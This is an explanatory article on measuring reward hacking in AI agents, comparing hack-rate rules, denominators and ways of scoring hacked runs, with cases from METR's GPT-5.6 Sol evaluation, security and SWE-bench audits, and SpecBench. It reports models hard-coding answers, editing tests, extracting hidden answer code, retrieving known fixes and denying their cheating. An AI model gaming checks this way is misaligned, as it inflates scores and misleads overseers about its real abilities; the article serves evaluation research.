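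In their second environment, Deng and colleagues define hacks by both scores and acts. The prompt says that "run_tests()" will evaluate the solution but does not show the function, so the model can write its own version, and passing it earns the full reward. A response is a hack if the model's function passes code that fails the real tests. It is also a hack if the function is "harmful", even when the code works. A harmful function accepts a placeholder that just returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real test suite. The paper therefore labels some correct programs as hacks in this environment but none in the other, so a 50% hack rate would mean different things in the two.

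### Attempts that fail

The fingerprint check in the escalation study compares files at the start and end of a run, so it cannot detect an edit that the agent later reversed or one that the system blocked. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts both. An attempt must be an action that the agent carried out, and the commands must show its purpose. Examples include editing the program that collects the results and returning stored public answers by part name. *OWE-Bench* records false claims of success separately.

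Whether failed attempts count as hacks can determine the entire result. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which gives agents very long software tasks, scored each of 1,300 runs from 0 to 1 for signs of exploitation. In 13.8% of runs, the score was at least 0.3, meaning that the agent had taken some action resembling an exploit. In 132 runs (10.2%), it was at least 0.85, meaning that the submitted work contained a clear way around the checks. The agent did not earn the reward in any of these runs. Under a rule that requires a passing proxy score, the same transcripts would therefore contain no successful hacks.

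The zero is better evidence about the benchmark's defences than about the agents. It also depends on which exploits the audit could detect, and the paper reports its rates as lower bounds. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses the same thresholds, and its lowest tier shows how broad "attempt" can be. That tier includes searching for solution files and consists mostly of actions that did not affect the outcome. Readers given only the attempt rate might think that these were all serious efforts to cheat.

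Other benchmarks also separate attempts from successes. When an agent crashes the grader or exhausts its memory, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) logs an exploit attempt but gives no credit. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) first records the act, then uses counterfactual repair to decide whether it succeeded, undoing the suspected exploit and recomputing the score.

### Six runs, four counts

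Suppose an agent does six runs on programming tasks, and the evaluator knows both its scores and what it did. The figures below are invented. The binary rule counts a run as a hack if it passes every visible test but fails at least one held-out test. The threshold rule requires a visible score of at least 0.8 and a held-out score of at most 0.2. The strict rule requires the run to pass every visible test and fail every held-out test. The act-based rule counts any run in which the agent tried to hack, even if the hack failed.

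| Run | Visible share passed | Held-out share passed | Conduct | Binary | Threshold | Strict | Act-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | Clean | – | – | – | – |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | Hard-coded answers | Hack | Hack | Hack | Hack |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | Honest bug | Hack | – | – | – |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | Edited a test | – | – | – | Hack |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | Failed tampering | – | – | – | Hack |
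| F | 1.0 | 0.1 | Memorised tests | Hack | Hack | – | Hack |
| Total | | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The hack rate is 50%, 33%, 17% or 67%, depending on the rule. Only A and B are classified the same way under all four rules. The binary rule counts B and F as hacks, but also C, which has an honest bug. The threshold rule excludes C, and the strict rule also excludes F, because F's memorised answers happened to pass a tenth of the held-out tests. None of the outcome-based rules can detect D, whose scores are identical to A's, or E, whose tampering did not raise its score.

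The classification of run F can also depend on the exact wording of a threshold. Beigi and colleagues' general rule covers gold rewards at or below the threshold, so it would include F if the threshold were 0.1. But their four classes require a hack to be below 0.1 and a narrow-honest response to be above it, so a response at exactly 0.1 is neither.

### Which runs belong in the denominator?

A hack rate also depends on which runs the evaluator includes in the denominator. Counting only the five runs that pass all the visible tests excludes E. The binary rule then gives 3 of 5 (60%), the threshold rule 2 of 5 (40%) and the strict rule 1 of 5 (20%). These three rates rise because E is not a hack under those rules. The act-based rate falls from 67% to 60% because E is a hack under that rule.

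*Countdown-Code* uses this smaller denominator when it tests whether hacking learned on arithmetic puzzles carries over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each problem had up to three visible tests. A judge model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values to satisfy them. The hack rate was the percentage of solutions passing the visible tests that the judge flagged. For one 7-billion-parameter coding model, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards.

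The denominator excludes solutions that fail the visible tests because they neither solve the task nor exploit the proxy. If it included them, a model too weak to pass any visible test would have a hack rate of zero, even though it had given no evidence of resisting exploits. Excluding them leaves this model's hack rate undefined, which more accurately describes what the evaluator knows.

That argument works for successful exploits, but it excludes E and other failed ones. Gabor and colleagues found agents whose hard-coding was so incomplete that it failed even the visible tests, and they warn against starting by keeping only runs that pass in studies that aim to find every hack.

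Counting hacks only among passing runs also makes the hack rate depend on how often a model passes honestly. Suppose two models each produce 10 successful hacks in 100 runs, but the first passes the visible tests in 20 runs and the second in 80. Their hack rates among passing runs are 50% and 12.5%, although they hack equally often. Someone deciding whether to trust a passing result needs the rate among passing runs, while estimating how many hacks will occur in the next thousand runs requires the rate over all runs.

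NIST reports a third combination, successful cheats as a share of all logs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, models cheated their way to a solution in at least 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. If models had solved the task in only 20% of logs, about a quarter of their solutions would have been invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what is an exploit, and whether the agent could inspect the tests.

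### What intent would add

Knowing an agent's intent would help separate runs that look alike in the logs. An agent might edit a test because it believes the test is wrong, or because it cannot solve the problem and wants to pass anyway. An evaluator who knew the reason could better predict what the agent will do when the tests are sound.

Most definitions leave intent out because it is hard to observe and can change while the behaviour stays the same. Beigi and colleagues took a fixed set of hacking programs and examined how a model reasoned about them at different points in training. At step 40, the model treated 82% of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that the output was wrong in 11%. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged a wrong output in 74%. If a hack required the model to recognise that the output was wrong, about a tenth of these programs would have counted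 as hacks at step 40 and about three-quarters at step 200.

Written reasoning is also incomplete. When the researchers asked the model directly how an exploit worked, about a third of the understanding they found was missing from its earlier reasoning. AISI reports that models often did not reason about their cheating at all and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. Some of the models' denials may have come from misunderstanding what the rules allowed.

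A rule based on stated intent would also favour models that write little, so *OWE-Bench* allows reasoning to support a finding but never requires it. It infers purpose from the commands, for example when an agent searches through the private seeds that determine what a test generator produces. This requires some judgement about intent, and *OWE-Bench* leaves eleven borderline cases uncounted, including one kind in which an agent took measurements through an edited copy of a checker.

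Inferring intent from an action can go wrong too. Deng and colleagues say that a harmful test function beside working code "shows the intent to hack". But one of their criteria for a harmful function is that it is strictly weaker than the real test suite. Read literally, this criterion could include a short set of tests a model wrote in good faith.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Outcome-based rules are better suited to checking whether a score is valid. In the six-run example, five runs pass every visible test, but only A and D also pass every held-out test, so correcting the score means removing B, C and F. The evaluator doesn't need to know that C's bug was an honest mistake, because it inflates an all-or-nothing score as much as hard-coding does. The binary rule is right for this correction, even though C is not a hack. It does not catch solution contamination, such as a copied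 bug fix, so the evaluator still has to check the logs for that.

An act-based rule that includes failed attempts is better for judging a model's conduct. It excludes run C and includes runs D and E. In run E, the agent might have succeeded against a weaker test, so an outcome-based rule would credit the model for the evaluator's precautions. The rule should still separate attempts from successes, since searching for an answer file is very different from submitting a disguised bypass.

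The threshold and strict rules are most useful when nobody can inspect every action. Deng and colleagues had more than 19 million responses to label, and a held-out score of zero was an easily computed sign of hard-coding. Evaluators can use such a rule to track how hacking changes during training, but it will miss exploits that come with partly working code. When evaluators can record both scores and actions, publishing them separately lets others apply a different rule, as the audit of 95 test edits does in the escalation study.

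## Why can a success rate mislead?

After labelling the hacks, an evaluator still has to decide how they count towards the score. A success rate, or pass rate, is the share of runs that pass the grader. It counts honest successes and hacked passes together, so the rate alone does not show what share of the passes were hacked.

### Three ways to count a hacked run

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks once and passes 40. The evaluator reads the logs and finds that 15 of the passes are hacks, which leaves 25 honest successes and 60 failures. The score is

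- 40/100, or 40%, if hacks count as successes,
- 25/100, or 25%, if they count as failures, and
- 25/85, or 29.4%, if the evaluator discards them.

The 25% figure is the honest success rate, which is close to what some benchmarks report as a hack-free win rate. If the labels are right, it is simply a count of what the model did. But people usually read a benchmark score as an estimate of how many such tasks the model can do, and for that purpose each treatment makes an assumption about the 15 hacked runs. Let q be the share of them in which the model would have succeeded if it had worked honestly. Its success rate would then have been

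(25 + 15q)/100.

Counting hacks as successes assumes that the model would have solved every hacked task without hacking (q = 1), which gives a success rate of 40%. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have solved none of them (q = 0), which gives 25%. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on the hacked tasks as it did in the other 85 runs (q = 25/85).

A hacked run does not show that the model was unable to solve the task honestly, so the evaluator seldom knows how likely an honest success was. An agent that finds the expected answer in its first minute has no need to work the problem out. If an agent turns to an exploit only after hours of failed attempts, an honest success was probably less likely. The evaluator can use the log to estimate whether the model could have solved the task, but the only direct test is to run the task again without the loophole.

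Discarding the tasks a model hacked changes which tasks the score covers. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard, and the model hacks mostly on the hard ones. The score would then be based mostly on easy tasks.

| Tasks | Runs | Honest successes | Hacked passes | Failures | Success rate without the hacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 23 | 2 | 25 | 23/48 = 47.9% |
| Hard | 50 | 2 | 13 | 35 | 2/37 = 5.4% |
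| All | 100 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 25/85 = 29.4% |

Easy tasks now make up 56% of the remaining runs (48 of 85) instead of half. Giving the two groups equal weight again lowers the score from 29.4% to 26.7%. This correction works only if each group still has some unhacked runs, because the evaluator needs them to estimate the model's honest performance on that group. If the hacks were concentrated on easy tasks instead, discarding them would make the score too low.

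Evaluators also have to choose how to treat failed exploits. Suppose that in 20 of the 60 failures the agent tried an exploit that did not work. The scores of 40% and 25% stay the same, but an evaluator who discards every run containing an attempt, whether or not the run passed, gets 25/65, or 38.5%. Also, 40% is no longer the most the model could have achieved, because it might have solved some of those 20 tasks if it had not spent its time on the exploit.

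Hacks that the evaluator misses count as honest successes under all three treatments. If the evaluator found only 12 of the 15 hacks, counting those 12 as failures would give a success rate of 28% instead of 25%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it reports that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected, though it cannot rule out hacks that its reviewers missed.

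### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of hacks made a far larger difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. For its software tasks, METR reports a 50% time horizon rather than a plain success rate. This is the length of task that a model is estimated to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person with the right expertise. A horizon of ten hours therefore does not mean that the model works for ten hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses this scale because the time a human expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

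METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human completion time, then taking the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The usual fit assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with that logarithm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

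For this set of tasks, METR defines cheating as behaviour that improves a model's performance in the evaluation by exploiting bugs in the environment or by "adopting strategies disallowed by the task", instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The definition is act-based, and its second part covers strategies that involve no bug. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

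METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings. The estimate can move this far because a time horizon is the task length at which a model's success curve crosses a chosen success rate. If the success rate falls by 20 percentage points each time task length doubles, a rise of 20 points at every length doubles the horizon. If it falls by only 5 points per doubling, the same rise multiplies the horizon by 16. Counting hacks on long tasks as successes raises the curve and flattens it, so the crossing point can move well past the longest tasks in the set.

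There were also few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. An estimate of 71 hours therefore relies mostly on extrapolation, and an estimate of 270 hours does so even more. The labels on a handful of runs can change either estimate a great deal. The interval became so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

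Each confidence interval describes only the uncertainty that remains after someone has decided how to count the cheating, so a reader who saw just "5 to 40 hours" would not learn that another defensible rule gives 71 hours. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

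METR concluded that none of the three numbers robustly measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Counting cheating as failure is a cautious choice for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it gives no credit for work the model did not do. For someone checking whether a model is dangerously capable, it is the least cautious of the three choices. It gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, leaving out any of those tasks that the model may have been able to do honestly.

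In November 2026 METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but an evaluator who finds a hack on one of them still has the same three options. An evaluator can also use evidence other than a success rate. METR (2026) relied mainly on one "speedrun" task and information from Anthropic when it judged the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

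### Two audits of passing runs

Unlike METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, two audits from the summer of 2026 include a second set of runs in which hacking was discouraged or blocked. These runs give a rough check on each treatment.

A success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts runs that contain cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 22 models that each attempted the same 23 tasks from a security benchmark. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed in 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but 78 of those passes involved cheating. Counting the 78 as failures leaves 132 passes and lowers the rate to 26.1%. Discarding them instead gives 30.8%, and also discarding the 89 failed runs that contained cheating gives 38.9%.

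The researchers then repeated the tasks with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. Total passes fell from 210 to 185, but passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174, or 34.4% of runs. That rise is what we would expect if the models could have honestly solved about 54% of the 78 runs they first passed by cheating. This is only a rough estimate of q, because some of the additional honest passes may have come on tasks where a model had previously cheated and failed, and the warning may have changed how the models worked in other ways.

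Part of the increase may come from the definition of a cheated pass. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the run contained any sign of cheating, whether or not the cheating produced the answer. A run in which the model tried to cheat, gained nothing from it and then solved the task would be among the 78. Counting that pass as a failure removes a real success from the score.

Claude Opus 4.8's results show that a model that cheats on tasks can still be able to solve them legitimately. With no instruction about cheating, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks, only 8 of them without cheating. With a milder instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. With the warning about automatic failure, it passed 14, also without cheating. The researchers estimate that chance alone can produce a difference of about four passes between two attempts at the 23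 tasks by the same model. The rise from 8 to 20 is far larger than that. The fall from 20 to 14 is slightly larger, so the sternest warning may also have discouraged some legitimate work.

The other audit comes from Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. In June, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. Like SWE-bench Verified, this benchmark uses bugs whose fixes may be available online or in a project's version history. A judge model read each run without seeing whether it had passed, and classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of deriving one.

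Cursor then removed the version history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% applies to the runs behind the original score, counting the retrieved fixes as failures would have lowered that score to about 32%, less than half the score the model achieved when it could no longer look them up.

| | Security benchmark, 22 models | SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
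|---|---|---|
| Hacks counted as successes | 41.5% | 87.1% |
| Hacks counted as failures | 26.1% | 32.2% |
| Hacked passes discarded | 30.8% | 71.4% |
| New runs with hacking discouraged or blocked | 34.4% | 73.0% |

In both audits, discarding the hacked passes came closest to the result of the new runs. We would expect this if the models hacked on tasks that were about as hard for them as the rest, or somewhat easier. It does not justify discarding in general, because when hacks are concentrated on the hardest tasks, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding removes the data that the evaluator most needs.

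The bottom row is an estimate too. The figure for the security benchmark excludes the 11 passes in which a model cheated despite the warning. The SWE-bench Pro figure is an ordinary pass rate that could still include fixes the model remembered from training. It could also be too low, because restricting internet access prevents legitimate uses such as reading documentation. Jain gives no error rate for the judge model, so the 63% is less certain than the two scores.

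The audit makes public benchmarks look unreliable, and Cursor has a commercial interest in that finding because it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor also published the result for its own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain writes that the company does not treat Composer's standard score as reliable.

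### Equal scores and falling scores

Two models can have the same success rate and very different hack rates. In the security audit, with no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 10 of the 23 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 2 of its 10 without cheating, and Gemini passed 9. Three other models passed 19 tasks each. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 without cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 15. The difference between 8 and 11 could easily be chance, but the difference between 8 and 15 is less likely to be.

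Kouremetis and colleagues also divide each model's total passes by its honest passes, which makes GPT-5.4's score "inflated" fivefold. This ratio is unstable with so few honest passes. One more honest pass would have reduced it from 5 to 3.3, so the plain counts are more informative.

In Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting also nearly tied, scoring 79.2% and 79.0%. With the version history removed and internet access restricted, Composer fell to 71.6% and GPT-5.4 to 75.2%. The same changes reduced Claude Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0.

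A model's success rate can fall even when the model has not lost any ability. In the 100-run example, the model succeeded in 40 runs, 25 honestly and 15 by exploiting a loophole. Suppose the developer closes the loophole, and the model then solves 6 of the 15 hacked tasks honestly. If nothing else changes, its success rate falls from 40% to 31%, but its honest success rate rises from 25% to 31%. A developer who tracked only the overall success rate might conclude that the fix had damaged the model and undo it. The same developer would keep a model whose success rate rose to 50% after further training, even if honest successes fell to 20 and hacks rose to 30.

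Closing a loophole can also change the task. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the material around a real codebase, and these may rightly allow access to the internet and the version history. If an evaluator blocks both, part of any drop in the success rate may come from preventing the agent from using abilities that a customer would want it to use. Whether a retrieved fix counts as a success also depends on what the score should predict, since the fix can be good code without showing that the agent could fix a new bug.

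The split between honest and hacked passes can also change with the instructions. METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. Jain saw more hacking attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. An honest success rate therefore applies to a model under one set of instructions, and a customer who writes different ones may get a different mix of honest and hacked passes.

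Developers differ in how they treat hacks, so two published scores may not be comparable even when they come from the same benchmark. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from its software engineering scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but did not check its cybersecurity scores for cheating in the same way. Readers can calculate the overall score under any of the treatments if the evaluator publishes four counts: honest passes, hacked passes, failures with an attempted exploit and other failures. To tell whether the hacks were concentrated on hard tasks, they need the same counts for each task.

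Even an accurate count of honest passes can overstate how many tasks a model solved, because honest but wrong solutions can pass weak tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found wrong solutions that would pass the tests for 28.5% of them. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on the others, even among tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Some of that difference may come from exploits, some from honest but faulty programs, and some from differences in difficulty that the ratings missed. In the example, removing every hack from the 40 passes would leave 25 honest passes, some of which could still be wrong.

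## What does a graded measure of true performance add?

A graded measure records how much of the task each run completed, so a program that mishandles one rare input scores higher than one that does almost nothing. A pass-or-fail measure would give both the same result. The grade can be the share of requirements the run met, the share of held-out tests it passed, or an expert's mark. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, for example, an agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its true progress was the share of those orders it recorded correctly.

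Suppose two programs each pass all 10 visible tests. The first then passes 9 of 10 held-out tests, and the second passes 2.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Binary truth | Graded truth | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10/10 | 9/10 | Fail | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 10/10 | 2/10 | Fail | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a correct program must pass every held-out test, both programs fail, and a binary measure gives them the same score. Moving the pass mark to 5 of 10 separates them, but then a program that passes 5 counts the same as one that passes all 10. A binary measure can also hide progress. If more training takes the second program from passing 2 held-out tests to passing 8, it still fails if it must pass all 10.

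The grades show how far each program falls short but not why. The second program might contain stored answers to the visible tests, or the model might have misunderstood the task.

### The signed proxy gap

When the proxy and the true reward are on the same scale, the signed proxy gap of a policy π is

g(π) = P(π) − T(π).

The gap between the proxy score and true performance is positive when the proxy score is too high and negative when it is too low. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the visible score was the share of orders the agent had marked complete, so an agent that recorded an order correctly but did not mark it complete scored below its true progress. Nearly all the honest failures in one of the paper's studies had negative gaps of this kind. Positive and negative gaps can cancel out, so a policy with an average gap of zero may still have some runs with badly inflated scores.

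*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* defines the gap only for rewards with a declared common scale, and warns against comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks without calibration. Converting an expert's mark out of 5 and a judge model's mark out of 10 to a range from 0 to 1 puts them in the same units, but a high score may still be harder to get on one than on the other. If the visible tests are easy and the held-out tests are hard, a mediocre program will have a positive gap even if it does not exploit the visible tests.

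Some of a gap may also have been there before any optimisation. The same paper suggests subtracting the base policy's gap, which is equivalent to subtracting the gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward:

g(π) − g(base) = [P(π) − P(base)] − [T(π) − T(base)].

A proxy that is wrong by a constant then has a corrected gap of zero. The paper shows what else the correction can reveal with an example of five possible outputs, where proxy A overrates two rare outputs and proxy B overrates a common one. For each proxy, the table compares the base policy with the policy that scores best after a limited adjustment, which is a simple stand-in for rewriting a prompt.

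| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap | Gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, scored by proxy A | 0.300 | 0.309 | −0.008 | – |
| Optimised against proxy A | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Base, scored by proxy B | 0.751 | 0.309 | 0.442 | – |
| Optimised against proxy B | 0.870 | 0.042 | 0.828 | 0.386 |

More than half of proxy B's final gap existed before optimisation. Optimisation added the remaining 0.386, and the true reward fell almost to zero. Optimising against proxy A also widened the gap, but the true reward nearly doubled. Readers can't tell from the gaps alone that one policy improved and the other got much worse, so the paper recommends reporting both scores as well.

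The correction removes a constant error, but not a difference in how fast the two scores rise. If real improvement adds two points to an easy visible score for every point it adds to a hard held-out score, the corrected gap will grow even without any exploit.

The gap between two scores can also be ambiguous when scores are very low. *hacktrace* (2026) reports pass rates on the visible tests and on all the tests for 20 training runs. Three runs collapsed and scored zero on both, so their gap was zero, the same as for a perfect model. Two others had a gap of 0.083, but one passed all the tests 38.3% of the time and the other never did. One run labelled as hacking had an all-test pass rate of 35.0%, higher than three of the runs labelled honest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by tracking the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge alongside the stronger judge's own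 score.

### Testing features separately and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between two graded scores. The benchmark has 30 systems-programming tasks, although the paper's full list names 31. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

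For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features as a real user might. In the SQL database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and one held-out query can require all three. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests. The reference solution passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

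The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Zhao and colleagues interpret a gap of zero as no hacking and any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests.

They did about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent they paired with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also works in a single chain but keeps the version that scores best on the visible tests. AIDE can branch, and it usually builds on the version with the best visible score.

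Most combinations of agent and strategy came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores were almost identical under the three strategies, and the gaps between its visible and held-out scores were about 43 to 48 percentage points.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The 27-point slope also comes from only about 30 tasks and describes the worst runs rather than typical ones.

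Zhao and colleagues also found that the average gap shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though it never reached zero. Visible scores were nearly the same for all the models. When every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score, so ranking models by gap is almost the same as ranking them by performance on the harder tests. Weaker models would therefore have larger gaps on this benchmark even if no model ever used an exploit.

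Longer search did not reliably close the gap. The average gap, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of runs, stayed above zero at every step. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps widened in the later steps, and the most severe gaps, measured at the 90th percentile, often grew too. No strategy worked best for every agent. Codex earned its highest held-out score with AIDE, the same strategy that gave OpenCode its largest gap.

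In one Codex run to write a C compiler, search replaced a better program with a worse one. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The agent later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. AIDE selected it because its visible score was higher.

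### Does a positive gap mean gaming?

The table of stored outputs is clearly an exploit, but deliberate exploits were rare among the representative programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, deliberate exploits, missed edge cases and features that worked separately but not together. The last category was the most common failure. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had introduced. The researchers write that this was "not the agent deliberately reward hacking", although it produced a 65-point gap between the two scores.

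*Hacking or Just Failing?* criticises the benchmark for counting the whole gap as hacking when most of it comes from failures like this one. The paper also gives a counterexample with three scripted runs. One agent made honest mistakes, another marked unfinished orders complete, and the third removed unfinished orders from the list it was scored on. All three had a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5, so the gap was 0.5 each time. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how the visible score changes when someone undoes the suspected exploit.

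Zhao and colleagues also added visible tests that combined features. If agents could build these combinations but had no reason to, the extra tests should have reduced the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that some combinations are hard to build.

A further test used a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The model developed it against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs for checking compilers. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its held-out tests. Gaming the visible tests cannot explain this gap of 14.5 points, because they were not used to develop the compiler.

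Nearly all of this compiler's failures came from 61 held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that accepts two. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which this compiler passes in full, so they were not held out for it. On the other 149 tests, it passed about 99, and its gap was about 31 points.

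Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking too, because the compiler was built to satisfy a test suite with no invalid programs. On that reading, anyone who misses a requirement that the tests don't cover has hacked the reward. At the other extreme, some agents' C compilers did not work at all and had a gap of zero. The median gap for agents using AIDE on this task was 55 points.

Zhao and colleagues defend the gap mainly on the grounds that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification calls for every combination those tests cover and states that the system will face complex, end-to-end use, so an agent that fully met it would pass both the visible and held-out tests. This is a good answer to the objection that the held-out tests are unfair, and it justifies treating the gap as a shortfall that the visible score conceals. But a model can fall short of a specification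 that it is trying to meet. Zhao and colleagues also describe the gap more modestly, as how far visible performance "can overestimate genuine implementation quality", and their evidence supports that description.

Optimisation can still widen the gap without any deliberate exploit, for example if a search keeps adding narrow fixes that each satisfy one visible test. Growth in the gap during search is therefore better evidence of this effect than the gap's final size. But starter code that passes no tests has a gap of zero, so even a legitimate program can show a growing gap as it begins to work. A fairer baseline would be an early working version, such as the real C compiler, which has a gap of 10 points.

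### Weights, partial credit and blind spots

Every graded score depends on how much each part of the task counts. In a test suite, each test usually has the same weight, so writing more tests for a feature makes that feature count for more of the score. Tests of invalid programs make up a fifth of the held-out score in SpecBench's C compiler task, so a compiler that handled every valid program but never rejected an invalid one would score 80%. The SQL database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes its score by 9 percentage points.

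Graders of written answers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that may have different weights. If the weights are equal, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out. But weighting criteria by their stated importance does not always help. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in two. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats the weights as a claim about importance that evaluators can check against experts' judgements. It also calculates the highest score a response can get after failing one core criterion, which is 90% if the least heavily weighted core criterion carries 10% of the score.

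Changing the weights does not always change the ranking. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored financial research reports from ten AI agents and gave double weight to questions that required deeper analysis, which they call "a design choice". Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first under five alternative weightings, but GLM-5.3 came first when the score counted only the questions that most experts address. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), three agents kept the same order under all four alternative weightings. Evaluators can easily recompute a ranking with different weights if they have kept the separate scores.

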